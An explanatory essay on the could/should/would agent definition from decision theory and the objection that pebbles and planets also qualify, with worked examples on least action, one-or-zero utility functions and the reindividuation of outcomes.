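# Is everything a decision-making agent? The could/should/would definition and the pebble objection

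## What a could/should/would agent is

A could/should/would agent, or CSA, is a system that chooses by listing actions it could take, estimating what would follow from each, and taking the one it ranks highest. A chess program, for example, goes through the legal moves, looks ahead from each one, scores the positions it finds, and plays the move with the best score. People appear to do something similar, at least some of the time, when they choose a path at a fork or a dish from a menu.

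The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. The name comes from Anna Salamon, who introduced it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. About a year earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked her and Steve Rayhawk to try to solve Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes of money and a near-perfect predictor. In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, Salamon (2009) planned a series on the results of that attempt. She started from the claim that nobody can say what the chooser in the puzzle should do before settling what would happen if he did it, so she set out to analyze the ordinary words "could", "would" and "should".

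### Choosing when only one thing can happen

A deterministic machine's present state and input fix what it does next. A deterministic chess program examines thirty or so moves, but it was only ever going to play one of them. This makes it unclear in what sense it could have played the others, or what it was doing when it compared them.

Drescher (2009) approached the puzzle by imagining a world inside a computer program, in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit. The program sets the world's starting conditions and the rule for calculating every later moment, so only one course of events is possible. A creature there has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge. It puts a positive value on fruit and a negative value on falling, so it moves right.

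Drescher holds that choosing consists of that process. In his book *Good and Real* he had already described choice as "a mechanical process compatible with determinism". He argues that if a predetermined outcome meant that no choice really took place, a predetermined total would mean that no arithmetic took place either. The numbers in a list determine their total, but someone who wants to know it still has to add them.

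The calculation is also useful. A creature that correctly anticipates the results of its actions will reach its goals more often than one that moves at random, or than a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything in particular because the future is already settled. The creature stays off the left-hand path because it worked out where that path leads, so the thought about the cliff affects its behavior even though the fall never happens. A commenter on Salamon's outline made this somewhat less strange by comparing it to how computers store facts. A computer can store a record that Obama is president and a record that McCain is president in the same form. Only one matches the world, but either can affect what a program does next.

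None of this settles whether the creature has free will. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, the computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) hold that a deterministic entity cannot have free will as people usually understand it, but can rightly believe that it does. Drescher's account of choice does not depend on either claim.

### "Could" as a label in a search

Drescher assumes that the creature could make either of the two moves it considers. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to define "could" without using synonyms such as "possible" or "able". It is easy to verify that there are three apples on a table, but harder to say what arrangement of matter corresponds to there being three when there could have been four. It is harder still if the world contains only apples and tables, with no agents. Yudkowsky concluded that possibility belongs to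 an agent's model of the world, not to the world itself.

Yudkowsky took his positive account from one of the oldest kinds of AI program, the planner. A planner starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. One simple method, forward chaining, collects the states that the program knows how to get to and labels each of them "reachable from START". If an action leads from a labeled state to a new one, the new state gets the label too. In his example, a driver who knows one road from San Jose to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley already has a route for the whole trip, though perhaps not the shortest. The program gives the actions themselves the label at the outset, because otherwise the search would have nowhere to begin.

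As a small worked example, suppose the fruit in Drescher's case hangs on a bush one step to the creature's right, so the creature must walk there and then reach up. At the start it can go left or right, and at the bush it can reach up or step back. Fruit is worth +10, a fall −100, and everything else 0. The search then runs as follows.

| Round | State newly marked "reachable" | Actions that lead there | Value |
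|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | none | 0 |
| 1 | Foot of the cliff | left | −100 |
| 1 | Beside the bush | right | 0 |
| 2 | Fruit in hand | right, reach up | +10 |

A third round adds nothing, since stepping back from the bush only leads to the start and no action leads away from the foot of the cliff. The program compares the values, finds that the fruit has the highest, looks up the chain of actions that leads to it and returns the first action, "right". It returns "right" every time it runs from the same start.

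The foot of the cliff has the same label as the fruit because the program found an action that leads there. In Yudkowsky's sense, the creature could go over the edge, even though it certainly never will. He accepts both statements because "I could jump off the cliff, if I chose to" describes a path from an action to a result, while "it is physically impossible that I will jump" describes which action the decision process will return. He warns that this use of "could" is easy to confuse with another that expresses probability. Saying that a person could have a heart attack at any time means that there is some chance of it, not that the person is able to have one at will.

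On this view, determinism seems to abolish choice because people misapply the label "impossible." When they hear that physics allows only one future, they apply the label to every action but one, though a planner reserves it for states it has ruled out. The search has to treat those actions as possible in order to compare them. The algorithm's actual output can't be identified from within the algorithm until it has finished running, and a programmer can't save effort by making it go straight to the right answer unless someone has already done the comparison.

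McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) gives an earlier, formal version of the same idea in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and their results. The function Result(a, s) gives the situation that follows if an actor does action a in situation s. This part of the theory leaves open which action occurs, so time branches. McCarthy then adds a rule for choosing between two actions, which leaves only one branch: if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), the actor does a₁, and otherwise a₂. In his example, "greedy John" prefers more money to less, and can end up with two million dollars by one action or one million by another. The axioms entail that John takes the two million, and the proof uses the one-million situation, which never occurs. McCarthy adds that the situations in such a calculation are rough sketches the agent uses to decide, not complete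 states of the world.

### Salamon's definition

Salamon's definition keeps what these machines have in common. To specify a CSA, one supplies a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, labelled as the actions it "could" take. For each alternative one supplies an expected payoff U(aᵢ), labelled as what "would" happen if the system took it. The algorithm must then search through the payoffs and cause the system to take the alternative with the largest one:

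chosen action = the aᵢ for which U(aᵢ) is greatest.

For the creature by the cliff, a₁ is "left" and a₂ is "right". U(a₁) is −100, and U(a₂) is 10 if we score "right" by the best state it leads to.

The single number U(aᵢ) runs two things together, and it helps to pull them apart. One is the predicted result, which is what the system's model says would follow from an alternative. The other is the ranking, the order of preference over predicted results, and this is where "should" comes in. Two creatures could agree entirely about the cliff and differ only in how much they mind falling. When someone writes a ranking as numbers, with higher numbers for preferred results, it becomes a utility function. A description that splits a system into alternatives, predicted results and a ranking is a decomposition of that system. (The outline spoke only of a "Could/Should Agent"; "would" joined the name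 with the full definition, and the abbreviation stayed the same.)

The definition requires the comparison of payoffs to bring about the action, so a machine that worked out all the payoffs and then acted on something else would not be a CSA. But the payoffs don't have to be any good. Salamon notes that one can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions with any made-up payoffs. A creature that scored the cliff at +50 and went over it as a result would still satisfy the definition.

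Salamon puts rivers, thermostats and evolution outside the class. All of them change the world, but none has an explicit model of what it could do and what would follow. A simple thermostat closes a switch when the temperature drops below a set point, without comparing how warm the room would get with the heating on and with it off. Evolution goes through many variants by producing them and letting most of them die, without estimating in advance how they would fare. Salamon also allows that much more powerful systems could take useful actions without any "coulds" or "woulds". Whether a system is a CSA therefore depends on how it arrives at its behaviour, not on how effective it is.

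She wanted to explain why such systems are useful, and she divided the problem into four parts. The first is that CSAs are common. Humans, some other animals and many programs, including game players and schedulers, have roughly this structure, which suggests that it is useful.

A could/should/would agent (CSA) is a physical system that goes through one sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and others "taking an action". Its success therefore can't be explained the way most people would explain it, by supposing that several real options are open and careful thought secures the best one. We still need to explain why a system with this sort of sequence should do better than a deterministic system built differently. Drescher's comparison with the random creature and the fatalist helps only a little, because both are bad designs. It leaves out the well-made machine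 that gets by without comparing anything, so it doesn't explain why a designer would want a CSA.

Salamon's third piece concerns the quality of the "woulds". The definition allows arbitrary payoffs, but a chess player's estimate of what would follow from a knight move is presumably not arbitrary. Some property makes it worth consulting, but she could not say exactly what that property is or how to write an algorithm whose estimates have it.

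The fourth piece is the hardest because if a system will in fact take a₁, then it is impossible for it to take a₂, yet it must still consider what would happen if it did. The system needs a reading of "if" that lets it combine "I take a₂" with everything else it believes, without concluding that the laws of physics would break.

### What "would" holds fixed

The system does not yet know which of its alternatives is impossible, so considering them all is less odd. But it still needs a way to decide what to keep the same and what to change when it imagines one of them.

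Philosophers know this difficulty well. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, starts from two statements that both sound true: if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature, and the universe would still have begun as it did. If the laws are deterministic, at least one of these statements is false under the standard theories, because the laws and the way the universe began together determine the choice you actually made. Gallow proposes a theory of such conditionals under which both statements are true.

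An example from Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* shows the problem with giving one up. Jocasta believes that the universe obeys a particular set of deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and since she wants only to tell the truth, she answers yes. This is clearly the right choice by her own lights, but working out what would have happened if she had said no doesn't show that "yes" was the better answer. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past would have been much the same and the laws would have been broken, so "no" would have been true as well. Other philosophers hold the laws constant and let the past vary, but then someone can ask her about a past event that would have been different, and "no" would again have been true.

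Drescher allows the past to vary with the choice. He defines a property P that a state of the universe has if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being in the air a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had property P, he only needs to raise his right hand now. He claims to have exactly as much choice about P as about raising his hand, because he cannot reasonably expect one without the other. He does not claim to change or cause anything in the past.

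The difference matters in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and you may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. If "would" tracks only what an action causes, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more, because the contents are already settled. On Drescher's reading, taking one box goes with having been predicted to take one box, and so with the million. Two CSAs with the same alternatives and the same desire for money will act differently if their designers gave them different "woulds". This is why Salamon describes the long quarrel over Newcomb's problem as one about which counterfactuals to use.

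Salamon next borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* (2009). Pearl represents a situation as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable had another value, he disconnects it from its causes, sets it to that value and works out the effects downstream. This gives a definite procedure for working out "would". The designer must still decide which variable to disconnect, so the list of "coulds" is partly a design decision too. Salamon counted at least three plausible choices, of which the most natural is the agent's own action. Her outline also discusses agents that choose a policy, meaning the rule that says which action to take for each input, and agents that choose as if settling the output of every system that runs the same algorithm.

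### What academic decision theory asks of an option

In academic decision theory the entries on the list go by the name of options. The standard theory tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility. For an option X, one version of the formula is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) · Cr(O | X),

which means: take each possible outcome O, multiply its utility by the agent's degree of belief that O will come about given X, and add up the results. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that the formula predicts nothing until somebody says what X may stand for. Even a complete account of a person's beliefs and desires will not tell us what the person does unless we know the options too.

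An agent's options have to be things it can do, but "can" has more than one sense. Schwarz uses two cases to pick out the sense he needs. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think about it, while a hiker at a junction will turn left or right depending on their beliefs and desires. So an agent can do something, in this sense, if an available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. This sense of "can" is compatible with determinism. Schwarz notes that people who build artificial agents take it for granted that an agent's architecture and inputs predict what it does.

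The wording of an option also matters. Suppose you find a shrub of blueberries, but you are 90% sure that the berries are poisonous tutsan berries. Eating a blueberry is worth 1 to you, being poisoned −100 and walking away 0. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, its expected utility is 1, so under the theory you should eat, but only because the description includes a fact you don't know. If the option is "eat a berry from this shrub", its expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.9, so you should walk away.

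Schwarz proposes several conditions on an agent's list of options. An option must be something the agent can make true, or else the theory might imply that a hiker acted wrongly by not flying. Every act within the agent's power needs an option that would produce it. No option may follow from a more specific one, so "raise a hand" is dropped if the list has "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". One might also require that the agent be able to become certain of an option simply by deciding on it, which rules out "eat a blueberry".

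These demands conflict in an example Schwarz takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A marksman controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of ways of holding the rifle. Each way needs its own option, but no marksman could become certain of the exact position of his joints just by deciding. Saying that he chooses only what to try or intend does not help much, since he could not specify his intention that finely either.

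Schwarz takes his solution from robotics. A robot's decision module sends commands to its motors, and what a command achieves depends on the floor and the walls. In the robot's system of beliefs, he gives each command a tag that describes nothing. The robot learns from experience that choosing a certain tag leads, say, to a move to the left with probability 0.8 and to no movement with probability 0.2, and it revises these figures when the floor gets slippery. The tags are the options, and Schwarz thinks we should model human choice in the same way. The forum writers had said something similar in their own terms. Yudkowsky treated actions as "primitively" reachable, and Salamon labelled them "primitively" as things the system could do.

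In his later paper, Schwarz adds that the robot's database should list the likely effects of each command but not its causes. In his example, Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000, and would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. That is no reason to hire it, but a machine that reasoned backwards from its choices to their causes might treat it as one. So the robot should treat its own commands as interventions from outside the causal order. Schwarz admits that this is false of the robot and of us, but says it may still be the best picture available to anyone who has to decide. Drescher wants to keep some of the backward reasoning, as in his example of the raised hand and the universe a billion years ago.

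Schwarz's robot stores its tags internally, and a mechanism turns the chosen tag into movement. Salamon's definition requires labelled alternatives and labelled payoffs but doesn't specify what counts as a label in a physical object. A commenter called SilasBarta raised this gap, objecting that a planet or a pebble seems to qualify as an agent too.

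## The argument that every physical system qualifies

SilasBarta first raised the objection under Salamon's outline, and returned to it when she published the full definition. He wrote that he could model any object as having a "could" and a "should" without making the model much more complicated. Salamon wanted to know why a designer would build a could/should/would agent instead of some other kind of machine. If he was right, that question would have little point, because every machine would be such an agent.

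Someone who read a draft of the definition had asked Salamon a similar question, about what other agents there could be. Salamon replied that beginning mathematics students expect to be able to add fractions straight across, and when a teacher stops them they demand to know why, as though every nice-sounding procedure were valid until somebody disproved it. She thought people trusted "could" and "would" in the same way, and that anyone designing an AI should distrust a concept until they know how to build a circuit that computes it. SilasBarta found this unhelpful because, although it might be a good reason to analyze CSAs, it didn't tell him what a non-CSA would be.

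### The planet and the pebble

His argument comes to this:

1. A system is a CSA if a description in terms of alternatives, predicted results and a ranking fits what it does.
2. The laws of physics imply where a body would go if things were different, and this gives the body its "coulds" and "woulds".
3. A body moves as if it were minimizing some quantity, and this gives it a "should".
4. A planet can only ever do one thing, but the same is true of a person, so determinism is no reason to count the person and leave out the planet.
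5. Therefore planets, pebbles and all other physical systems are CSAs.

SilasBarta never laid the argument out in steps, and he left the first step unstated. His original example was a planet, which "should" change its velocity according to the law of gravitation and "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions and masses. The pebble came from Yudkowsky, who had written that one can find the laws of physics inside a single pebble. An observer who has learned the laws from the pebble can work out what would happen to it in any circumstances. The observer can then assign zero utility to everything the pebble "could" do except obey the laws, so that what the pebble does has the highest utility.

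Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, had already made a remark that SilasBarta considered much the same as his own. Salamon had asked in the outline why anyone should design CSAs instead of look-up tables (stored lists of inputs and outputs) or "non-agent-like jumbles of wires". Nesov answered that he saw no salient distinction: "Agent is one kind of jumble of wires." He meant that an agent is a very compressed equivalent of some look-up table. This does not imply SilasBarta's conclusion, because every agent could be a jumble of wires even if most jumbles of wires are not agents.

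Another commenter came closer to SilasBarta's position. He pointed out that people are made of meat, and he distrusted any theory that could find preferences in a person but not in a tree or a rock, even if theirs would be "ridiculous preference, but preference nonetheless". If a theory does draw a line between them, he wanted a rigorous account of where it falls and why.

SilasBarta's point about determinism is sound, and Salamon would not dispute it. Using Yudkowsky's example of jumping off a cliff, SilasBarta argued that physics determines a planet's path no more strictly than it determines a person's choice not to jump. This shows that determinism is a bad reason to exclude planets, but it gives no reason to count them as agents.

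The "coulds" are more doubtful. SilasBarta's planet could go elsewhere if the bodies around it were different, but the entries on Salamon's list are different actions in the same circumstances. Drescher's creature, for example, considers going left and going right with the fruit and the cliff where they are. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) make a similar distinction for causal models in general. A modeler may set any variable to any value and work out what follows, but on their account an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out some series of steps with the information and resources it had. A modeler can therefore halve the mass of the sun in a model of the solar system, even though the Earth could not have halved it.

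So the argument needs a set of alternatives for a body whose surroundings stay fixed. Physics does have something of the sort.

### A utility function for a sliding pebble

SilasBarta suggested that the planet prefers low free energy, the quantity chemists use to predict which way a reaction will go. One of his critics doubted that free energy has much to do with orbits and mentioned the principle of least action instead. The action of a path is the body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the whole trip. According to the principle, in simple cases a body follows the path with the least action out of all those it might take between two given points in a given time.

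Suppose a 1 kg pebble slides across frictionless ice and covers 1 m in 1 s. No force acts along its path, so we can ignore potential energy, and the action is ½mv² multiplied by the time. Steady motion at 1 m/s gives ½ × 1 × 1² × 1 = 0.5 J·s. If the pebble went at 0.5 m/s for half a second and at 1.5 m/s for the other half, it would still cover the meter, but the action would be ½ × 0.25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 J·s. To describe this as a decision, we call the paths alternatives and define the utility of each as minus its action.

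| Alternative | Action (J·s) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s all the way | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 m/s for half a second, then 1.5 m/s | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| At rest for half a second, then 2 m/s | 1.0 | −1.0 |

If the pebble travels at 1 − d for the first half second and at 1 + d for the next, the action is 0.5 + 0.5d², so any unevenness makes it larger. Steady motion therefore has the least action and the highest utility, and it is the motion we see. The decomposition is complete, with a list of paths, a utility for each, and a ranking with the actual path at the top.

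This is an odd sort of decision, though, because all the paths on the list end one meter away after one second, so whoever draws up the list must already know where the pebble will be. Drescher's creature has to find out where each path leads, and it chooses between paths because they lead to different places.

### Why the action makes a poor preference

SilasBarta's critics on the forum also objected that the same motion maximizes many different functions, and nothing singles out one of them as the preference. For example, of all the ways the sliding pebble could cover 1 m in 1 s, steady motion has the lowest top speed, because a pebble that ever goes slower than 1 m/s must go faster at some other time. So we could say that the pebble prefers a low top speed and doesn't care about the action.

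The two preferences agree on the best path but rank some other paths differently. Suppose one path goes at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second and covers the remaining 0.8 m at a steady 0.89 m/s, while another goes at 0.5 m/s and then 1.5 m/s. A pebble that cared about action would prefer the first path, because its action is about 0.556 J·s and the second path's is 0.625 J·s. A pebble that cared about top speed would prefer the second, which never goes above 1.5 m/s. Observing the real pebble could not show which preference it has, because it takes neither path.

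A physicist would object that the action is not an arbitrary choice, because the same recipe works for orbits, pendulums and ice, while top speed does not. That is true, and it is a good reason to put the action in a physics textbook, but the critic answered that the recipe works equally well for a person. A man walking to the shops obeys the same laws of motion as the pebble, and this has nothing to do with why he wants to go there. If the action were a preference, people and pebbles would all have the same preference, and we would need another word for whatever makes one man go to the shops and another stay at home.

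Another commenter raised a mathematical problem. Physical law requires the action along a body's path to be stationary, not necessarily least. Stationary means that a very small change in the path leaves the action practically unchanged. This is true at a minimum, but it can also be true where some changes of path would raise the action and others would lower it.

A mass on a spring does not always follow the path with the least action. Suppose a 1 kg mass lies at rest on a smooth table, attached to a spring that would swing it back and forth once every two seconds if disturbed. While the mass lies still, its action is zero. On another possible path, it moves out 10 cm and comes back, tracing half a sine wave. The action for this path is about +0.037 J·s if the trip takes half a second, but about −0.037 J·s if it takes two seconds. The mass lies still in both cases, so if its utility were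 minus the action, it would be taking the lower-utility option in the two-second case.

One reply on the forum was that CSAs can't escape local optima either. A chess program often misses the best move because it doesn't look far enough ahead, but people still call it a CSA. Lying still, however, is not even a local optimum for the mass on the spring. A two-second trip of one millimeter would have less action, and there are better paths arbitrarily close to the real one.

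SilasBarta can avoid this problem by dropping the action and assigning a high utility to whatever path the laws of physics determine, and a low utility to every other path. His pebble argument already did roughly this. This version is much safer, but it makes the remaining objection stronger.

### The planet that wants to be a whale

A critic objected that preferences have to allow for failure, so a planet being on course to hit the Earth doesn't mean that it should hit the Earth. SilasBarta answered that the critic was projecting his own preferences onto the planet, whose "should" was simply to follow the laws of motion. The critic replied that "maybe the planet wants to be a whale instead, but can't," and that we can't learn what a planet wants by watching it.

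SilasBarta at first denied this because turning into a whale would not minimize the planet's free energy. The critic pointed out that this confuses what the planet can do with what it would like to do. People want things they can't get, and these wants matter because an opportunity to satisfy them sometimes turns up unexpectedly. Others can also know in advance that someone with such a want would welcome help. SilasBarta then conceded that, if wanting the impossible counts, he had no evidence that the planet did not want to be a whale. He added that the planet had not identified being a whale as a goal it was pursuing, and could not take even the first step toward becoming one.

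I think the whale does less damage than it seems to.

The example shows that behavior alone doesn't determine the planet's preference, which is a problem for anyone who claims to know that preference, but it doesn't show that the planet has none. It also shows where a CSA can go wrong. Drescher's creature might reach for the fruit and have the branch snap, because its prediction is separate from what happens. In the description of the pebble, the "prediction" can't be wrong, because the observer worked it out from what the pebble was going to do anyway.

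### A utility function for anything

The safe version of SilasBarta's move needs no physics at all. Take any system, write f(x) for the action that its policy gives for input x, and define

U(x, a) = 1 if a = f(x), and 0 otherwise.

For every input x, the action with the highest utility is f(x), which is the action the system takes. So every policy maximizes some utility function. The proof doesn't depend on what the system is made of or how it works. For the pebble, the input x is its position, its velocity and the forces on it, and the action a is its next movement.

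A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C gets a utility of 1 for "on" at 17°C and for "off" at 22°C, and 0 for the opposite actions. Suppose an electrician wires it backwards, so that it turns the heating off when the house is cold and on when it is warm. If we swap the ones and zeros, the thermostat's actions again have the highest utility, so by this standard no thermostat ever malfunctions.

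This construction came up in the comments on Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), a post on the same forum. Tim Tyler argued that a utility function can represent any behavior a computer could reproduce, including a thermostat's or a robot vacuum cleaner's. The function ranks the output the system produces above all other possible outputs. Another commenter asked him several times to write down the thermostat's utility function, and complained that he himself could think only of the tautological one, which assigns 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to everything else.

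Tyler replied that Pythagoras's theorem is a tautology too, and is still useful. But the theorem rules out some things, such as a flat right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 6, while the one-or-zero function rules out no behavior. Tyler also argued that we can learn from a utility function where an agent is trying to steer the future. Ordinary utility functions do have this advantage. If we know that a woman wants to catch a flight, we can guess that she will find a taxi if the trains stop running, even if we have never seen her do it. With the one-or-zero function, we would have to find out what she does before we could assign it a 1.

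The same thing happens inside a computer. A program that can compute f can also compute U, by running f and checking whether the answer matches a. So it has to compute the action before the ranking, whereas a planner such as Yudkowsky's computes the values first and gets the action from them.

An even simpler utility function assigns 7 to every action in every situation. No action is then better than any other, so whatever a system does is among its best alternatives. The same function fits a pebble, a grandmaster and a tossed coin. It does make all actions tie, and Salamon's definition has no rule for breaking ties, so someone who insists on a single best action will want the one-or-zero function. The fact that some utility function fits a system means little, because the constant function contains no information about the system and the one-or-zero function contains only a copy of its behavior.

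### Trading belief against desire

A person's decomposition is somewhat arbitrary, so the pebble can't be ruled out just because its own decomposition is arbitrary. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why human preferences should divide into beliefs about the world and values, and raises the possibility that the division is an accident of evolution.

One commenter illustrated the difficulty with an agent that can have either an apple for certain or a ticket that gives it a banana with probability 0.5. The agent likes bananas twice as much as apples, so if an apple is worth 1, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent is indifferent between them. An agent that assigned the banana a probability of only 0.2 but liked bananas five times as much as apples would also be indifferent, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. We therefore can't tell from the choice between the apple and the ticket which agent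 we are dealing with.

The change does cause inconsistencies elsewhere, as the commenter warned it might. Suppose a coin decides whether the ticket wins, and we offer the agent a choice between an apple if the coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails. An agent that thinks heads has a probability of 0.5 won't care which it gets, but one that thinks the probability is 0.2 will want the apple on tails. To hide this difference, we have to change all of the second agent's values, so that everything is worth 2.5 times as much to it when the coin lands heads and 0.625 times as much when it lands tails.

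| Offer | Heads 0.5, ordinary values | Heads 0.2, altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Apple either way | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 |
| Banana on heads | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Apple on heads | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Apple on tails | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |

The two agents will now agree about every possible bet on the coin. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes the general point that infinitely many sets of probabilities are consistent with the same choices. Savage gets a single set by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever state the world is in, but his axioms don't imply this, and no choice the agent makes could confirm it. Most of us would say that an apple doesn't get tastier when a coin lands heads, but we would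 be relying on our general knowledge of apples and people, not on the agent's choices.

Nesov went further and showed that a second probability function can replace utilities. We first adjust the utilities so that they are all positive and so that multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability P gives products that add up to 1. These products form the second probability function, Q, and the expected utility of any event A is Q(A)/P(A). Nothing marks P as the function that contains the beliefs. An equal mixture of P and Q can replace P, and an event whose expected utility was r will then have an expected utility of 2r/(1 + r). Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.67, 1 and 1.33. The order is the same, so the agent has the same preferences as before, although half of its new "belief" function is Q, which mixes belief and desire.

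The commenters also discussed a less mathematical case, in which someone hurts a dog after it barks and the dog barks less from then on. One could say that the dog now believes barking leads to pain, or that it now values barking less. One commenter insisted on the first description because he took an animal's basic values to be fixed. Another replied that the dog's brain may simply have weakened the connections that lead to barking, and that such a change is no more a belief than a value.

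In very simple systems, the distinction between belief and value seems to disappear. A commenter considered a weight on a spring with a damper, which returns to its resting position after a push. Only the force in the spring carries information about where the weight is, so if the system has a belief, it is that force. The same force also pulls the weight back, so it has to be the system's value as well. He wondered at what point between this device and an intelligent agent belief and value begin to separate.

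All this weakens the complaint that SilasBarta's choice of function was arbitrary. If having several possible decompositions disqualified a system, people might be disqualified along with pebbles. A commenter under Salamon's outline suggested a way to tell the two apart. An interpreter has to start with a guess about what a system prefers. For a rock, different guesses will lead to different results, but a human's structure may make most reasonable guesses lead to about the same result. The commenter only suspected this, and he did not know how to carry out such an interpretation. If he is right, the difference between people and pebbles lies in their structure and can't be determined from their behavior.

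### How finely may we divide the outcomes?

The claim that every policy maximizes a utility function may seem to conflict with decision theory, which is supposed to rule out some patterns of choice. The theory requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If he prefers C to A instead, no utility function fits, because U(A) would have to be greater than U(B), U(B) greater than U(C), and U(C) greater than U(A).

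Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences are circular, but he has a sensible reason for each.

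The usual remedy is to divide "home" into two outcomes: staying home rather than going to Rome, which is pleasant, and staying home rather than mountaineering, which is cowardly. Maurice then prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home with cowardice. These preferences are no longer circular, and we can give the outcomes utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The problem is that this works for everyone. Filipović invents an investor called Herb who cares only about his returns but has taken odd dislikes to certain combinations of stocks. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences look irrational, but they become transitive if we distinguish "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". The same method can remove any cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and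 Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's question, "Where will it all end?" If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, the requirement of transitivity no longer excludes any preferences.

The one-or-zero function is the extreme case of this recipe. Because U(x, a) depends on the input x as well as the action a, the same action counts as a different outcome in every situation. Maurice gets a 1 for staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and a 0 for staying at home when he could have gone up a mountain, and we don't need to know anything about cowardice to assign these values. In the same way, what the pebble does at each point on the ice counts as a separate outcome.

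Broome's solution was to limit the divisions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is plausibly such a difference, because it makes staying at home worse. Another version of the rule lets us divide outcomes freely but requires people to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Either rule would exclude most one-or-zero functions, because it's hard to think of a reason why a pebble's steady slide should be worth more than an uneven one.

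This rule requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable. Broome accepted this and used it to argue against the view, descended from David Hume, that reason can condemn an inconsistent set of preferences but never a single preference. Filipović doubts that the rule can be applied without circular reasoning. He changes Maurice's story so that, if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But to know that, we must already know whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two cases differently. Filipović would rather stop dividing outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some kinds of decision and not in others.

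Other philosophers have looked for the limit in what the agent cares about. According to Mamou, James Dreier would allow Maurice's distinction if Maurice cares about how staying at home compares with the particular alternative he turned down. The test is whether Maurice would prefer home-when-the-alternative-was-Rome to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou thinks the test gives wrong answers in some cases. He invents Mauricette, who loves skiing and has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she doesn't prefer home to the mountains under any description, but her preferences make as much sense as his. Mamou's view is that decision theory assumes a description containing everything that matters to the agent and doesn't address whether that description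 is right.

This division of labor is reasonable for people, because we can ask Maurice and Herb what matters to them. It doesn't help with the pebble. Decision theory describes what follows if a system has preferences over certain outcomes, so we would need to know that something matters to the pebble before we could use the theory to describe its choices, and the theory was never meant to establish that.

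### What the construction proves

SilasBarta is right that a decomposition always exists, because the one-or-zero function provides one for any system with a policy. The critics' objections about free energy and least action don't apply to that function. If being a CSA only meant that such a description fits, his conclusion would follow and the term would be useless.

Salamon's definition also requires the comparison of payoffs to cause the action. The pebble may have seemed to qualify because she allows made-up payoffs, but the pebble's payoffs are ones an observer assigned to it. If he changed them, the pebble would still slide across the ice exactly as before.

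One commenter asked SilasBarta if it would be good enough to base the distinction on whether we could in principle observe a physical process in the system that represents its alternatives and the utility of each. The commenter said we have some evidence of such a process in chess computers and none in pebbles. SilasBarta agreed that this would be enough, as long as someone could specify which observations count as evidence that a system has considered several alternatives. He thought this was easy to see in chess, but that laying down rules that would work for any physical body was "messier than AnnaSalamon thinks".

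## Looking inside for a comparison of alternatives

The most direct way to exclude pebbles is to check whether a system compares alternatives. A commenter on Salamon's outline defined an agent as an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. If the agent cares about consequences, the evaluation includes predicting what each output would lead to. He wrote that to classify a system, "you need to look at its internal dynamics." Nothing that happens inside a planet could count as evaluating several choices, so his definition excludes planets.

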